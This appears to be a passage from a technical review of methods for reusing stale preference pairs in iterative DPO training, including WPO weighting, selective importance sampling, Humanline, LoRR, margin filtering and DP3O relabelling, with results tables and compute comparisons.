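Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs, whose responses came from other models, and on a hybrid dataset that adds responses from the policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

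| Data and loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, DPO | 20.6 (0.7) | 28.2 (0.5) |
| Other models' responses, WPO | 24.4 (1.4) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Hybrid, DPO | 37.9 (1.2) | 44.2 (1.2) |
| Hybrid, WPO | 42.0 (1.7) | 45.8 (1.3) |

The weights raised the win rate by 3.8 and 5.6 points when training on other models' responses. Adding the policy's own responses under ordinary DPO raised it by 17.3 and 16.0 points, so the gains from the weights were about a fifth to a third as large. The weights also helped on hybrid data, though only slightly for Llama-3.

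WPO would probably downweight stale pairs less than pairs written by other models. In the earlier tests by Shen and colleagues, chosen responses had an average log-probability of −108 when the policy wrote them and −362 when other models did. At roughly 400 tokens each, the uncorrected weights would be about 0.76 and 0.40. A stale response whose log-probability has fallen by 0.05 per token keeps 95% of its weight, and a pair of them keeps 90%, so WPO would treat the pair almost like a fresh one.

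*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that because WPO leaves out the old policy's probability, its weight is a correct importance weight only if the data came from a model that was equally likely to write any response. Responses that both the old and current policies favour already appear often in the data, and WPO also gives them more weight. The confidence correction reduces this overweighting but doesn't remove it.

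WPO also leaves DPO's margin unchanged, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out. The chosen response can still become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further.

### Accepting or rejecting individual tokens

A stale response may contain only a few tokens that the current policy would choose differently. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* therefore tests each token separately, using a method it calls selective importance sampling (SIS):

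1. For each token, divide its current probability by the probability the old policy gave it. This is the token's ratio.
2. Find the largest such ratio among the old policy's most likely tokens at that position.
3. Accept the token with a probability equal to its own ratio divided by the largest ratio.
4. Give accepted tokens a weight of 1, and leave rejected tokens with their original ratio.

Suppose the old policy assigned tokens A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the current policy assigns each 50%. The ratios of current to old probability are 0.83 and 1.25, so SIS accepts A two thirds of the time and always accepts B. The accepted tokens are half A and half B, as they would be if sampled from the current policy.

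The paper's conclusion that a weight of 1 introduces no bias is correct for the accepted tokens alone, but SIS also keeps the rejected ones. In this example, the rejected A tokens bring A's total weight to 0.57, while B's is 0.40. Both should be 0.50. SIS therefore introduces some bias in exchange for less variable weights.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO and the related methods DAPO and GSPO, and varied the number of updates per set of responses. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks after 1,600 training steps.

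| Method | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.05 | 49.14 | 48.58 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.59 | 51.64 | 51.92 |
| DAPO | 51.24 | 51.54 | 48.81 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.14 | 53.41 | 52.92 |
| GSPO | 52.44 | 50.12 | 49.03 |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.54 | 52.22 | 50.19 |

Accuracy was lower at 16 updates than at 4 for every method, although it didn't always fall steadily. SIS raised accuracy in every comparison but didn't make the methods less sensitive to staleness. Between 4 and 16 updates, DAPO lost 2.4 points without SIS and 2.2 with it, while GSPO lost 3.4 points either way. SIS helped about as much on the freshest data as on the stalest, so it probably works mainly by making training more stable in general.

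SIS accepted between 80% and 95% of tokens even at 16 updates, but most whole responses may have been off-policy. If each token independently has a 95% chance of acceptance, the chance that all 200 tokens in a response are accepted is about 0.00004.

The experiments don't cover DPO, whose loss has no importance ratio for SIS to replace. A developer could ignore rejected tokens when computing the DPO margin, but that would be a different method and need its own test. Sixteen updates is also much less lag than a pair accumulates over several rounds of iterative DPO.

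### Moving the reference instead of weighting the pairs

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, left the pairs alone and changed how the loss uses the reference model. Their method makes two changes, which work with DPO, GRPO and other losses that compare a policy with a reference:

- Every $k$ steps, the reference takes on the policy's current weights just before the next update, so it stays slightly behind the policy.
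- For each token, the method limits the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's to a range of 0.22 to 4.48 before computing the loss. Tokens outside this range contribute no gradient.

The motivation comes from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh argue that alignment works best on data that reflect the outputs people think a model is likely to produce, and that limiting the ratio approximates this. They acknowledge that psychologists developed the theory to describe choices about money and that it may not apply to text, but the experimental results don't depend on whether it does.

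One test of Humanline compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on other models' responses with the same model trained on its own fresh responses, using the same prompts and reward model. With ordinary losses, training on fresh responses gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on the other models' responses. With Humanline, training on the other models' responses did about as well as online training. Humanline helped only slightly when the data were already fresh.

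Most of the improvement came from updating the reference. Without those updates, performance was as bad as with ordinary offline training. Closing the gap completely also required limiting the ratios. Some of the harm that developers attribute to old data may therefore come from an old reference. An old reference can't explain all of it, since Lanchantin and colleagues found a large benefit from fresh chat responses even when the reference never changed.

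This result seems to conflict with the idea that resetting the reference while reusing old pairs is dangerous. When the reference is only one step behind the policy, every margin stays close to 0, so a pair that the policy has already learnt still gets about half the maximum gradient weight. The damage depends on how many times training reuses the pair. The Humanline chat experiments trained on a fixed dataset, so they don't show what happens when a buffer brings back the same pairs for five rounds.

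Updating the reference model also caused instability. In maths experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, updating the reference at every step made the reward collapse, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked. With that change, GRPO reached 59.3% on the MATH500 test set when it generated new responses only once every 64 steps, the same score as when it generated them at every step. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh also had to adjust the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, by a factor of 0.1 to 4.

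Training with Humanline on the quarter of offline responses with the lowest average log-probability per token under the starting model, between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. A policy's own old responses would usually fall outside this quarter, since a drop of 0.05 per token is small compared with that range. That makes Humanline promising for stale pairs, but it would need to be tested on pairs from earlier rounds before anyone could rely on it.

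### Replaying data with resets

Reusing data too often can also damage the policy. In *Sample-Efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on its first batch 200 times before continuing with ordinary DPO. Its maths performance never recovered, even after training on all the remaining data. Iterative DPO rarely repeats pairs that often. Under the accumulation rule with uniform sampling, training uses a first-round pair about 2.3 times over five rounds.

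LoRR trains on each batch of prompts several times. Before each pass, it partly resets the policy by moving some of its weights halfway back to their original values. This limits how far repeated training can move those weights. If every pass pushes them the same distance in the same direction, they never end up more than twice that distance from where they started.

LoRR mostly replays prompts rather than pairs. On each pass, the current policy generates new responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a pair. LoRR replaces some of these pairs with pairs from the original dataset, whose share rises to half by the last pass. An extra loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response also grows with each pass.

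With three passes of LoRR, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 28.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 27.2% for three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO and 26.1% for a single round. Nearly half of LoRR's lead over iterative DPO came from one extra correct answer on AIME24, which has only 30 questions. LoRR did better with SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, scoring 29.9% compared with 26.8% for iterative SimPO.

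These comparisons changed the resets, the data mixture and the loss together, so they don't show that old pairs contributed anything. But they suggest that developers who plan to reuse data heavily should limit how far the policy moves. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that using more passes, such as ten, became less effective later in training.

### Dropping pairs the policy has learnt

A developer could also filter the buffer by margin rather than age. With the original model as the reference, a pair with a large margin barely affects the DPO gradient, so removing it should save compute with little loss of training signal. If half of a batch has margins of 30 at $\beta=0.1$ and the other half is unlearnt, with margins of 0, removing the learnt half would halve the compute and keep 91% of the total gradient weight.

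Removing every pair above a certain margin is risky because it leaves mislabelled pairs in the data. The few pairs whose labels go against the judge's usual preference have large negative margins and high weights. The correctly labelled majority normally offsets them, but after filtering they push the policy in the wrong direction. A safer filter would also remove pairs with large negative margins, or check their labels first.

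If the developers reset the reference model, every margin returns to 0, so they need to measure margins from the original model instead. They also need to recheck the removed pairs from time to time, since later training can reduce a pair's margin and make it useful again.

The Humanline results offer some support for a different filter, based on how likely the responses are. Training on the least likely quarter of responses worked worse than training on the rest, but that comparison doesn't show whether removing the quarter would be better than training on the full dataset. A pair can also have likely responses even though the policy has learnt it completely, so the two filters remove different pairs.

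### New labels for old responses

Rescoring old responses with the current reward model fixes outdated labels but leaves the responses unchanged. The benefit depends on how good the original labels were. Among the reward models that Nie and colleagues trained for Meta's chatbots, the December model was less than 2 points more accurate than the September model on the September comparisons, so rescoring those comparisons would have helped little. On the October comparisons, it was 16 points more accurate. Pairs that an outdated reward model labelled are therefore the best candidates for rescoring. Pairs that an earlier policy judged itself are also good candidates if the policy's judgement has since improved.

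The reward model may need correcting before it rescores old pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how to correct it without collecting new labels. The procedure trains the policy for a while, then gives each old human comparison an importance weight, which is higher when the current policy is more likely to write its responses. It then refits the reward model on the weighted comparisons and continues training the policy.

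This method did better than standard RLHF, DPO and WPO on summarisation and chat. It still has the usual weakness of importance weights, since the theoretical upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The experiments used reinforcement learning to train the policy, so iterative DPO might not benefit as much.

A reward model can also supply a probability instead of a simple winner. Zhang and colleagues use this in DP3O, a method for offline training with three steps. They fit a separate preference model to the original pairs, use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is better, and train the policy towards a mixture of that estimate and the original label. The target is

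$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With a smaller $\alpha$, the DPO weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which equals $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, becomes $q-\sigma(\beta m)$. Training then widens the margin until the policy's implied preference, $\sigma(\beta m)$, reaches $q$, and narrows the margin if that preference exceeds $q$.

This matters for pairs that stay in a buffer for several rounds. With hard labels, every pass widens the margin a little more. With $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\hat p=95\%$, the margin stops growing once it reaches 29. For two nearly equal responses with $\hat p=52.5\%$, it stops at 1. These limits hold only if the reference stays fixed, because each reset returns the margin to 0 and training then widens it by the same amount again.

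The soft labels reduce variance because they use a probability, such as 70%, in place of a label that would come out one way 70% of the time and the other way the rest. They add bias if the preference model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as $\alpha$ rises towards 1, and every value below 1 that they tested did better than ordinary DPO.

They compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the judge. The win rates are averages of the results against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

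| Method | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed only half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, it beat iterative DPO. At 45%, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, compared with 39.9% for DP3O, presumably because each round trained on more labels from a preference model that had learnt the noise. Soft labels are therefore most attractive when the original labels are unreliable.

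Relabelling can help even though the preference model learns from the same pairs as the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a DPO-style model and a separate preference model on data with randomly flipped labels. The DPO-style model memorised the random labels but the preference model couldn't, so the preference model's estimates are less likely to repeat individual labelling mistakes. The gains were smaller on larger models, where DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

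### Replacing one response

If only one response in each pair can be fresh, it should probably be the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues found that on-policy rejected responses mattered more than on-policy chosen ones. This makes sense because an old rejected response may contain a mistake the policy no longer makes, while a good old answer can still be a useful target.

The finding comes from data in which other models, some much stronger than the policy, wrote the off-policy responses. The chosen response in a stale pair instead comes from an earlier and usually weaker version of the policy. If a new response is better, keeping the old response labelled as chosen would teach the policy to prefer the worse answer. Developers therefore have to score both responses again, and swap the labels or discard the pair if the new response scores higher. This will happen more often as the policy improves,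 until few of the old chosen responses are worth keeping.

### How much compute do these methods save?

The table shows the work needed to prepare one pair, excluding DPO training, assuming that the reward model is the same size as the policy and that a fresh pair comes from eight candidate responses, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

| Option | Responses to generate | Responses to score |
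|---|---|---|
| Apply WPO weights | 0 | 0 |
| Filter by the margin from the last training pass | 0 | 0 |
| Filter by an up-to-date margin | 0 | 2, with the policy |
| Rescore the pair | 0 | 2 |
| Replace the rejected response | 1 | 2 |
| Make a fresh pair | 8 | 8 |

WPO adds almost no computation because DPO already computes the probabilities it uses. SIS adds about 1% to the time of each training step, but it requires the old policy's token probabilities, so a system that keeps pairs across rounds would have to store those probabilities or keep the old checkpoint.

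A model can score an existing response much faster than it can generate a new one, because it can process all the tokens of an existing response at once but has to generate new tokens one at a time. In the tests by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO, and the Humanline version took about twice as long.

The saving is smaller for iterative DPO, which generates responses in large batches. DP3O's 1.55 hours include training the preference model, which iterative DPO also needs. The remaining difference of 1.12 hours is roughly the time needed to generate and rank the new responses. With that extra time, iterative DPO gained 4.7 points with clean labels.
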